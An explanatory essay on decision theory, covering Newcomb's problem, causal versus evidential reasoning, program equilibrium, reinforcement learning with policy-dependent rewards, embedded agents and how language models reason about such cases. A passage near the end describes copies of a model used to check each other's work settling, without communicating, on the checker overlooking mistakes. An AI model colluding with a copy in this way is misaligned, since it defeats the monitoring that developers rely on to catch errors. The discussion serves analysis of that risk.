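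These are good reasons for wanting a theory that covers predictors, but few real predictors meet the definition exactly. For example, as Yudkowsky says, some people blush more easily than others whatever they intend. The pollster that Neal describes fits the definition even less well, because it bases its predictions on players' birthplaces and heights. The definition also requires that a payoff depend only on choices the agent will definitely face. A hitchhiker who would refuse to pay may die in the desert without reaching the cash machine, so his case seems to fall outside the definition.

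The definition also includes games that look unfair. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of Fiona, their functional decision theorist, would act. Fiona always loses and other players can win, even though the payoffs don't depend on how anyone reasons. They think we should compare her result with that of a causal decision theorist who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They admit they have no general way to translate a game that is unfair to one theory into the matching game for another.

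Decision-determination separates Newcomb's problem from the gum story, as Nozick had asked one-boxers to do, but it won't persuade Rachel. She agrees that the psychologist paid people for being the type to refuse, but by the time she chooses, her type can no longer affect his payment.

### Paying a dollar for a box that is probably empty

Rachel at least left with more money than she brought. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a case, called Adversarial Offer, in which a causal agent gives money away although he is free to leave. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her predictions are 75% accurate, and he cannot randomize his choice in a way she can't foresee.

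Whichever box he buys, there is only a 25% chance that it holds the $3. On average he makes

0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25

so he loses 25 cents, and an evidential decision theorist keeps her dollar. The causal agent calculates differently, because his choice can't affect what the seller did yesterday. Let p₁ be his credence that she expected him to buy the first box, p₂ that she expected him to buy the second, and p₀ that she expected him to buy neither. The first box is full with probability p₀ + p₂ and the second with probability p₀ + p₁. These add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of the boxes must have a probability of one half or more. That box is worth at least

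½ × 3 − 1 = 0.50

and he buys it. As soon as he has paid, he agrees with the seller that it is probably empty.

This is a version of Death in Damascus in which the boxes cost money. If the buyer follows Joyce's advice and deliberates until neither box looks better than the other, each seems to have at least an even chance of holding $3, so he still buys one.

Lewis's reply doesn't help here, because the buyer could have kept his dollar and so can't blame the loss on poor options. He also does badly by the causal theorist's own comparison. With the contents of the boxes held fixed, people who buy a box are on average 25 cents worse off than if they had walked away. But people who walk away can do badly by that comparison too. If the seller predicted their choice correctly, both boxes were full, and they would have gained $2 by buying either one. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, two-boxers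 always get more than they would have by taking one box, given what the boxes contain.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer knows on Monday that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and he expects, as an onlooker would, to lose 25 cents on it. So he pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing. Philosophers use the term "Dutch book" for a set of deals that guarantees a loss.

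### How a causal theorist can answer

The seller needs very little accuracy, which matters because a defender of causal decision theory might deny that anyone could predict the buyer well enough. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then expects to gain at least 5 cents, but the seller makes 5.5 cents on average. People are predictable even when it puts them at a disadvantage. By October 2020, one online program had played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents and won 61% more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program is even easier to predict, because the seller can read its code and run it.

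Tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict would protect the buyer. But causal decision theory never gives him a reason to prefer the coin, since at best he is indifferent between tossing it and choosing one of the boxes. The seller can also empty both boxes if she sees him using a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so a causal agent won't do it.

Another defence is that a theory needn't give the same advice on different days. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept this for Newcomb's problem, where a causal agent can no longer influence the contents of the boxes once the prediction has been made. They note that evidential decision theory changes its advice in a similar way when both boxes are transparent and the player sees what they hold. But the buyer's prediction was made before Monday, so he loses no influence over it between Monday and Tuesday, and he doesn't see what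 the boxes hold. His view changes only because Tuesday's purchase has become his present choice.

That seems a stronger complaint than the one about Newcomb's problem, though it depends on how much a Dutch book proves. Abram Demski made a related argument and wasn't sure how persuasive it should be. A causal theorist who distrusts multi-stage puzzles still has to explain the simple sale, which has only one stage.

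She could also amend her theory. Requiring a ratifiable choice doesn't work, because once the buyer knows what he will do, some other option always looks better. Following the plan he would have committed himself to on Monday isn't enough either, because he then refuses to pay the 20 cents but still buys a box in the simple sale. A theory based on plans must also say when a plan starts. Suppose a player decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor examines her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. If she follows the plan that looked best at her first decision, she takes one box, because she made that decision before the prediction. Without the peppermint, her first decision would come after the prediction, and she would take both boxes.

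A better amendment lets the buyer hold several sets of probabilities, including one in which the first box is probably empty and another in which the second box is. He values each option using the set that makes it look worst. Both boxes then look like bad deals, so he buys neither, but under the same rule he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

Oesterheld and Conitzer call their case a "devastating counterexample to orthodox, two-boxing CDT". The word "orthodox" matters, because the amended buyer keeps his dollar and still two-boxes. The case counts against a causal agent who trusts a single set of probabilities about someone who is predicting him. It counts against two-boxing only if the amendment fails for other reasons.

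### Imposing a theory on everyone

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that philosophers say one theory does better than another without defining "better". He proposes scoring a theory by the average utility people would have if a policy-maker made the whole population follow it, perhaps by teaching it in schools.

He also proposes personal decision theory, which tells each agent to choose the act that she believes would be best for her in particular. He defines causal decision theory as choosing the act that would be best on average if everyone did it. Suppose smoking would make 60% of people better off and 40% worse off. If everyone followed causal decision theory as he defines it, everyone would smoke, and 60% would get the better result. If everyone followed personal decision theory, each person would smoke only if it made her better off,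 so everyone would get the better result.

Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than personal decision theory, on two assumptions:

1. The beliefs that each theory relies on are correct. For personal decision theory, this means that every agent knows exactly what utility each act would bring her.
2. A person's decision theory affects her utility only through what she does.

The argument relies mostly on its first assumption. If everyone knows exactly what each act would bring her and chooses the best, nobody can do better by choosing differently. The conclusion that causal decision theory does worse also depends on an unusual definition. Lewis's formula uses the agent's own credences, including what she knows about her own tastes, so a causal agent who hates smoking needn't smoke just because other people enjoy it. Sjölander suspects that some earlier writers had this personal version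 in mind.

Newcomb's problem breaks the second assumption, because the predictor may respond to the theory itself. Causal and personal decision theory both recommend two boxes, and evidential decision theory recommends one if the predictor is accurate enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the chance of a two-box prediction would rise if the policy-maker imposed causal decision theory instead of evidential. Imposing causal decision theory gains each player $1,000 and costs her $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so it scores higher only if

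Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

A predictor who reads each player's reasoning after the lesson would easily raise Δ above a tenth of a percentage point. But the lesson might have no effect on the predictions of one who relies on birthplaces and old counts, and in that case two-boxers get more money. So a predictor can have an excellent record and still give the policy-maker no reason to teach one-boxing.

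Teaching people to choose at random can earn them more money than teaching them either theory. Suppose a predictor fills the box for anyone who is more likely than not to take only one box. If everyone has a 49% chance of taking both boxes, the box is always full and each player averages $1,000,490. Nozick's version of the problem prevents this because the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to choose at random, such as by tossing a coin.

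Sjölander's score clearly answers a policy-maker's question, and a two-boxer can accept it. The policy-maker acts before the predictor does, so teaching people to one-box causes the boxes to be full. If the lesson came after the prediction, Δ would be zero and causal decision theory would win. The score therefore doesn't show what a player should do once she is in front of the boxes.

### A causal agent that can rewrite itself

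A program that can edit its own code is a policy-maker for its own future choices. Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would replace its decision rule with one that takes one box, because the change would cause the predictor to fill the box. He imagines a causal agent called Reena, who doesn't know which problems of this kind she will meet. She resolves to do whatever Gloria would do in each of them, which he says turns her into Gloria.

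She wouldn't go quite that far if she kept to causal reasoning. Suppose she can rewrite herself at noon on Monday. One predictor examined her on Sunday and has already filled a box or left it empty, and another will examine her on Tuesday. Nothing she does on Monday can change Sunday's prediction, so she wants her new self to take both boxes from the first predictor. Tuesday's predictor will examine the new code, so she wants her new self to take only one box from the second. She calculates that the best new rule depends on whether a predictor examined her before or after the rewrite. This remains true even if Sunday's predictor foresaw the rewrite, in which case he also foresaw that she would take both boxes and left his box empty.

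Gloria takes one box from both predictors, as a timeless decision theorist would. The difference also affects how Reena treats other agents. After the rewrite, she has reason to cooperate with copies of her new code, because writing it causes them to cooperate too. She has no such reason to cooperate with a stranger who independently came to reason like her.

*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) lists Newcomb's problem among the failures of causal decision theory, noting that a causal agent would overwrite its code before the prediction but would still take both boxes if it hadn't. A causal theorist sees no conflict, because the two acts have different effects. Rewriting the code on Monday causes the predictor to fill the box on Tuesday, but leaving $1,000 behind on Wednesday doesn't change what is in the box.

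Wanting to get rid of your decision theory doesn't always count against the theory, either. Yudkowsky shows this with a case he calls the Alphabetical Box. A superintelligence that can read your thoughts will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes purely by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Any parent who could rewrite her own mind to choose that way would do it, but nobody would conclude that considering consequences is irrational. Yudkowsky therefore counts such a wish against a theory only when the problem that prompts it is fair, and a causal theorist can again dispute whether Newcomb's problem is fair.

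Yudkowsky and Soares believe that functional decision theorists never want to rewrite themselves in fair problems. That would be an advantage for an agent that expects others to examine it, since it wouldn't need to foresee the examination and rewrite itself in time.

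## Building AI agents that others can predict

Computer programs meet the conditions of Newcomb's problem much more easily than people do. Neal's pollster has to stage fake games and bribe witnesses, and it still learns only how certain groups of people tend to choose. To predict a program, you can copy it, give the copy the same input and see what it does. You can then reset the copy and try different wording, all without giving the original program any information about the tests.

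Language models are a little harder to predict because they generate text partly at random. A model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine how likely each word is, and a random number generator then selects one. Someone who has the weights and the generator's starting value can predict the exact reply. With only the weights, they can estimate the model's policy by running it many times and counting how often it gives each reply, but they can't tell which reply it will give on a particular occasion.

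Many instances of one model can also run at once and interact. They are much more like the twins in the prisoner's dilemma than any two people are, although their instructions and earlier conversations usually differ.

### Programs that read each other's code

In Soares and Fallenstein's example of the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. In a program version of this game, each player submits a program that chooses for them, and each program can read the other's code before it chooses. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

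One such pair consists of two copies of a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. Each player gets 2. If either player had submitted a different program, the other player's program would have defected, and the player who switched would have earned at most 1. A causal decision theorist can accept this reasoning because she picks her program before the other program reads it, so her choice causes the other program to cooperate.

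Testing whether two programs have identical code is fragile. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one program's code would make the two defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. A program could instead simulate the other and copy what it does. But if both programs do this, neither ever finishes, because each has to simulate the other simulating it.

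*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues, uses proof instead. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove in Peano arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, nobody can get 3 by defecting against FairBot.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved that they cooperate. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

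1. The second FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of A. So if A is provable, B is true.
2. For the same reason, if B is provable, A is true.
3. Suppose "A and B" is provable. Then A and B are each provable, and by the first two steps both are true.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it is provable.
5. Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

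The two programs can be written in different programming languages, and they can even search for proofs in somewhat different logical systems. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also treats a pair of FairBots as a program equilibrium, since a player who switched to a defecting program would lose the other's cooperation. The result depends on what each program does when it finds no proof. If each cooperated unless it could prove that the other would defect, the same five steps, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", would show that both defect.

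FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everybody, although it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues think this is a real fault, because much of the world cooperates blindly. For example, somebody with a cold could see herself as playing a prisoner's dilemma against the virus, which cooperated in the sense that it could have mutated to make her far sicker but didn't. She shouldn't cooperate in return by infecting her friends.

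They therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot defects against programs that always cooperate, but still cooperates with FairBot and with itself. The extra proof has to assume that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because it finds no proof that the program will cooperate, and an inconsistent system would contain such a proof.

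No program does best against every opponent. For example, an opponent could cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates would do better against that opponent than PrudentBot does.

FairBot may have to search through infinitely many proofs. If it checks only proofs up to a certain length, the argument still works as long as the limit is high enough, and Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs with limited resources. Caspar Oesterheld found a method that needs no proofs. His program cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each simulation in the chain has a 5% chance of being the last. The last program cooperates, so every program before it does too, and the chain is 20 programs long on average.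 Against a program that always defects, Oesterheld's program still cooperates 5% of the time and is exploited when it does. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that programs like this one and programs like FairBot can cooperate with each other.

All of this assumes that each program can read the actual code of the program it is playing against. It also leaves bargaining unsolved. If there are several ways to cooperate and each side prefers a different one, a program can't decide which to choose just by proving that the other will cooperate.

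### When rewards depend on the policy

Developers rarely write an AI agent's policy by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries various acts, estimates the reward from each, and shifts towards those with the highest estimates. The standard theory assumes that the reward depends on the situation and the act. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) asked what happens when the reward also depends on the policy.

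Suppose an experiment randomly assigns a self-driving car to drive cautiously on some days and aggressively on others, and other drivers can't tell which. Caution will probably do better, because the fall in accidents outweighs the slower journeys. But once drivers know that this type of car is always cautious, they cut in front of it, and the cautious policy does worse than it did in the experiment. People have reported drivers doing this to cautious self-driving cars.

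In Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box holds 10 or nothing and the clear box holds 5. The predictor knows the agent's policy but can't foresee its random choices, so the probability that it fills the opaque box equals the agent's probability of taking only that box.

| Agent's chance of taking one box | Average reward when it takes one | Average reward when it takes both | Average overall |
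|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The best policy is to always take one box. But under any policy, taking both boxes gives a reward 5 higher than taking one. A program that learns by comparing the rewards of the two acts will therefore take both boxes more and more often, and its average reward will fall towards 5.

Bell and colleagues proved that this happens generally. If a program keeps trying every act, ends up with accurate estimates and increasingly chooses whatever looks best, any policy it settles on must be ratifiable, meaning that no other act would do better given that policy. Here, as in the ordinary Newcomb problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. A program that stops experimenting early can avoid two-boxing by luck, because if it settles on one box and never tries both, it never discovers the extra 5.

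But if the predictor can foresee the act itself, the same learning method teaches the agent to one-box. With a 99% accurate predictor, the opaque box is nearly always full when the agent takes it alone and nearly always empty when the agent takes both. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't favour either side of the philosophical dispute. What the agent learns may depend on whether the predictor has the starting value of the agent's random number generator.

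Sometimes the program never settles on a policy. In the Damascus case, the best policy is to choose each city half the time. But a program that chooses whichever act looks best, apart from an occasional random trial, keeps switching cities, much as the man kept changing his mind. Other programs vary their choices more smoothly as their estimates change, but Bell and colleagues found a problem with three acts where these don't settle either. Its only ratifiable policy is to choose each act a third of the time, and whenever the program comes close to that policy, further learning moves it away again.

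A program could avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem by comparing whole policies. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies the infra-Bayesian approach to simple problems like this one.

### Agents that predict their own actions

Another approach lets the agent learn from its own choices. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, describe agents whose hypotheses are about entire universes, each of which contains the agent. An ordinary learning agent updates its beliefs about the world only on what it sees. An embedded agent also updates them on what it does, because its own act is evidence about which universe it lives in. If h is the history so far, a is an act, e is what the agent might see next and λ₁ to λₙ are the possible universes, the agent uses

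P(e | h, a) = P(λ₁ | h, a) × P(e | λ₁, h, a) + … + P(λₙ | h, a) × P(e | λₙ, h, a)

A causal agent would replace P(λ₁ | h, a) with P(λ₁ | h), and do the same for the other universes. Lewis's formula differs from the evidential one in the same way.

Meulemans and colleagues show how this can lead to cooperation. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly, and each cares only about the current round. Neither knows that they are identical. Each gives some probability c to the other being a copy of itself, and otherwise assumes that the other's policy is independent of its own. Let x be the chance that an independent player cooperates this round. Then the two acts are worth

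Cooperate: 2 × (c + (1 − c)x)

Defect: 1 + 2 × (1 − c)x

The difference is 2c − 1, so the agent cooperates once it is more than 50% sure that it faces a copy.

Suppose c starts at 25%, and that half of all independent players would defect in the first round and a quarter would defect in both of the first two. Copies always act alike, so each round of mutual defection makes it likelier that the players are copies:

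| Rounds of mutual defection so far | Probability that the other is a copy | What both agents do next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | Defect |
| 1 | 40% | Defect |
| 2 | 57% | Cooperate |

From then on they always cooperate. But the result depends heavily on their initial beliefs. If half of all independent players would go on defecting forever, c never rises above 40% and the agents never start to cooperate. A constant defector could also exploit them, since it would look like a copy during the first two rounds and collect 3 in the third.

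Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses makes a high starting value of c reasonable, because a universe with two identical agents has a shorter description than one with two different agents. That is true when comparing any one universe of each kind, but there are far more ways for two agents to differ than to be the same, so the preference for simplicity doesn't by itself put c above one half.

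### Judging an act the agent never takes

Once an agent is certain to cooperate, it again has to divide zero by zero to calculate the value of defecting. Meulemans and colleagues deal with this by starting with beliefs that give every act a positive probability, shrinking the probability of the unchosen acts towards zero, and using the value that the conditional probability approaches.

In a single prisoner's dilemma, for example, an agent might give a probability of 1 − ε to both players cooperating and ε to both defecting. Given that it defects, the probability that the other player defects is ε/ε = 1, however small ε is. Defecting would therefore earn 1, while cooperating would earn 2. The other player reasons in the same way, so both cooperate and neither sees anything that contradicts its beliefs.

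Suppose the agent instead assigns probability ε to defecting while the other player cooperates. However small ε becomes, the other player is certain to cooperate if the agent defects, so defecting would earn 3. In both cases the agent becomes certain of mutual cooperation as ε shrinks to zero, but it should cooperate in the first case and defect in the second. More generally, if a share s of ε goes to mutual defection and the rest to the agent defecting alone, defecting is worth 3 − 2s, and the agent should cooperate only if s is more than one half.

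So someone has to specify where the shrinking probability goes. Meulemans and colleagues do this by giving all the agents a shared distribution over the universes that could have existed. Each agent uses the true probabilities for any act it might take, and the shared distribution for any act it never takes. The agents are in an embedded equilibrium if each one's policy is best by this standard.

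If each policy in the distribution can vary independently, the result is game theory's usual standard, the Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone, and both players defect. If the distribution contains only pairs of identical policies, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that such a restriction might arise naturally, through shared genes for example, or that a designer might impose it by making a program play against itself.

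The restriction to identical pairs is easy to defend when the two programs are copies of each other. When they are merely similar, as Player and Model are, choosing the distribution requires deciding how likely Model would have been to change if Player had. The rule restates that question in terms of probabilities but doesn't answer it.

It does avoid the counterpossibles that functional decision theory relies on. When an embedded agent considers defecting, it supposes that it is running a different program in one of the universes it already considered possible. This is close to Kocurek's *de dicto* reading of "my algorithm".

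Meulemans and colleagues say that their theory captures some of the core intuitions of functional decision theory. It does so in the twin prisoner's dilemma, but the theory is evidential, and its agent updates on everything it has seen. Unlike a functional agent, it should therefore pay the predictor who sends the termite letter, and it takes both boxes when it can see that both are full.

They also argue that interventions are artificial for an agent inside the world, because nothing from outside the world changes what it does. They add that the agent predicts less well if it ignores the evidence its own choices provide. A causal theorist can reply, as Bob does in Yudkowsky's example, that she ignores this evidence only when comparing her options.

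Even ordinary agents can learn to cooperate in the repeated game if they consider the hypothesis that the opponent's act copies their own. Such an agent cooperates with its twin because it wrongly believes that its act causes the twin's, and nothing it observes contradicts this belief.

Experience can also fail to correct worse mistakes. Meulemans and colleagues prove that when agents are uncertain about rewards, any set of deterministic policies can be stable, in the sense that each agent does the best it can given its beliefs and sees nothing to contradict them. An agent might believe that any departure from its routine would be disastrous, and so never try one and find out otherwise. Embedded agents can also get stuck this way by treating the departure itself as evidence that they live in a bad universe. The agent that refuses to cross Troll Bridge makes a similar mistake.

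### AIXI inside its own world

An embedded agent is part of the universe it is trying to predict. It can count on learning to predict that universe only if its hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent in it. AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, doesn't meet this condition. It considers every environment that a program could generate, gives more weight to simpler ones and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. But no program can compute what AIXI does, so its hypotheses leave out any world that contains another AIXI. It also treats itself as outside the world, like somebody playing a video game.

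Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied the most direct repair: having AIXI predict a single sequence made up of its own acts and what it sees. They proved that this "joint AIXI", unlike the original, can fail to learn about an extremely simple world in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives a reward equal to that number. For some sequences of acts, the agent repeatedly becomes unsure whether the next reward will match its act, even though every previous reward has.

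The failure is connected to the fact that joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, because a program may stop producing output. Wyeth and Hutter showed that if they rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, the agent eventually learns to predict any deterministic world. They doubt this works for worlds that involve chance.

Their proof lets an adversary choose the agent's actions, and no program could generate the sequence that causes the problem. Joint AIXI might never produce that sequence, so nobody knows whether the agent would behave badly if it chose its own actions.

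Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by giving their agents access to an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that use the same device. The agents can then include one another in their hypotheses. But they must all consult the same device, so part of their agreement is built in. The agents also could not run on any real computer.

### What language models say and what they do

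Like embedded agents, language models learn to predict actions and observations together. This is partly why Meulemans and colleagues chose the evidential formula. Predictive models estimate what tends to follow an act, and it is hard to make them perform an intervention. Reinforcement learning may then push a model towards whatever earns reward, so the model may not act on the decision theory it endorses in conversation.

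In 2024 Oesterheld and others published a set of questions for testing how models reason about Newcomb-like problems. Some questions had uncontroversial answers and tested ability, while others tested attitude by asking about cases on which decision theorists disagree. Models that did better on the ability questions tended to favour evidential decision theory.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses questions of both kinds. One is what a player should do in a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy that can't see the player's choice. Another is whether Alice, who is about to play Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, should buy and wear a sleep mask. The mask is much like the blindfold an evidential decision theorist would pay for. A third is whether waking up late causes heart attacks if a gene causes both.

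The experimenters measure how similar two models are by counting how often their answers agree. Two models that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so a score of 67% is only halfway between chance and complete agreement. The models then receive a signal of their similarity, which can lead them to cooperate when they play a prisoner's dilemma. But two models could agree on every question and still play differently, because what a model says can differ from what it does.

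For a causal decision theorist who cares only about her own payoff, the signal should make no difference. A model that responds to it may be treating its own choice as evidence about the other's, but it may also just care more about models like itself. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that the other player has already cooperated. Its choice is then no longer evidence of anything it doesn't know, so an evidential reasoner would defect, whereas a model that cared about its own kind would still cooperate. (An updateless agent might cooperate too.)

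Even two instances of the same model are less like twins than they seem. Suppose each cooperates 70% of the time and has its own random number generator. Their choices match only 58% of the time, and when one defects, the other still cooperates 70% of the time. One instance's choice is therefore evidence about the other's only to somebody who doesn't know the 70% figure, which may include the model itself.

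### Copies and extortion

Developers can still do better by thinking about policies. If each instance cooperates with probability p, the average payoff is

2p² + 3p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + p

so it rises steadily as the instances cooperate more. Like Sjölander's policy-maker, a developer acts first, so she has an ordinary causal reason to make p high. Training may work against her, though. For any given p, an instance gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating. Bell and colleagues point out that when an agent plays a symmetric game against its own policy, that policy is ratifiable only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Two copies that learn separately by comparing acts can therefore settle only on defecting. The developer could avoid this by rewarding both copies for their joint total.

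She may not always want copies to cooperate. If she uses one instance to check another's work, both might get higher rewards when the checker overlooks mistakes. Instances that reason like Hofstadter's superrational players could settle on this without communicating. A checker that treats its choice as independent of the other instance's, or a different model, might be safer.

Extortion raises the same conflict between acts and policies. Anybody who has a copy of a model can search for a threat that works and then use it on every instance. Suppose that giving in costs 1, that refusing costs 10 because the extorter carries out the threat, and that extorters threaten the model with a probability equal to its chance p of giving in. Its average loss is

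p × (p × 1 + (1 − p) × 10) = 10p − 9p²

A model that never gives in loses nothing, and one that always gives in loses 1. But causal and evidential agents give in once the threat has arrived, because they then lose 9 less than by refusing, and a program that learns by comparing acts will learn to do the same. Even a program that adjusts its whole policy in small steps can get stuck giving in. If it always gives in and tries refusing one time in ten, its average loss rises from 1 to 1.71, so it goes back to always giving in. A developer who wants the model to refuse may have to make refusing its starting policy.

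Refusing is a good policy only if most extorters first check how the model responds to threats. Some will make threats without checking, and each time the model will lose 10 by refusing instead of 1 by giving in. With these numbers, the model loses less on average by refusing only if this prevents more than nine threats for every one that still comes.
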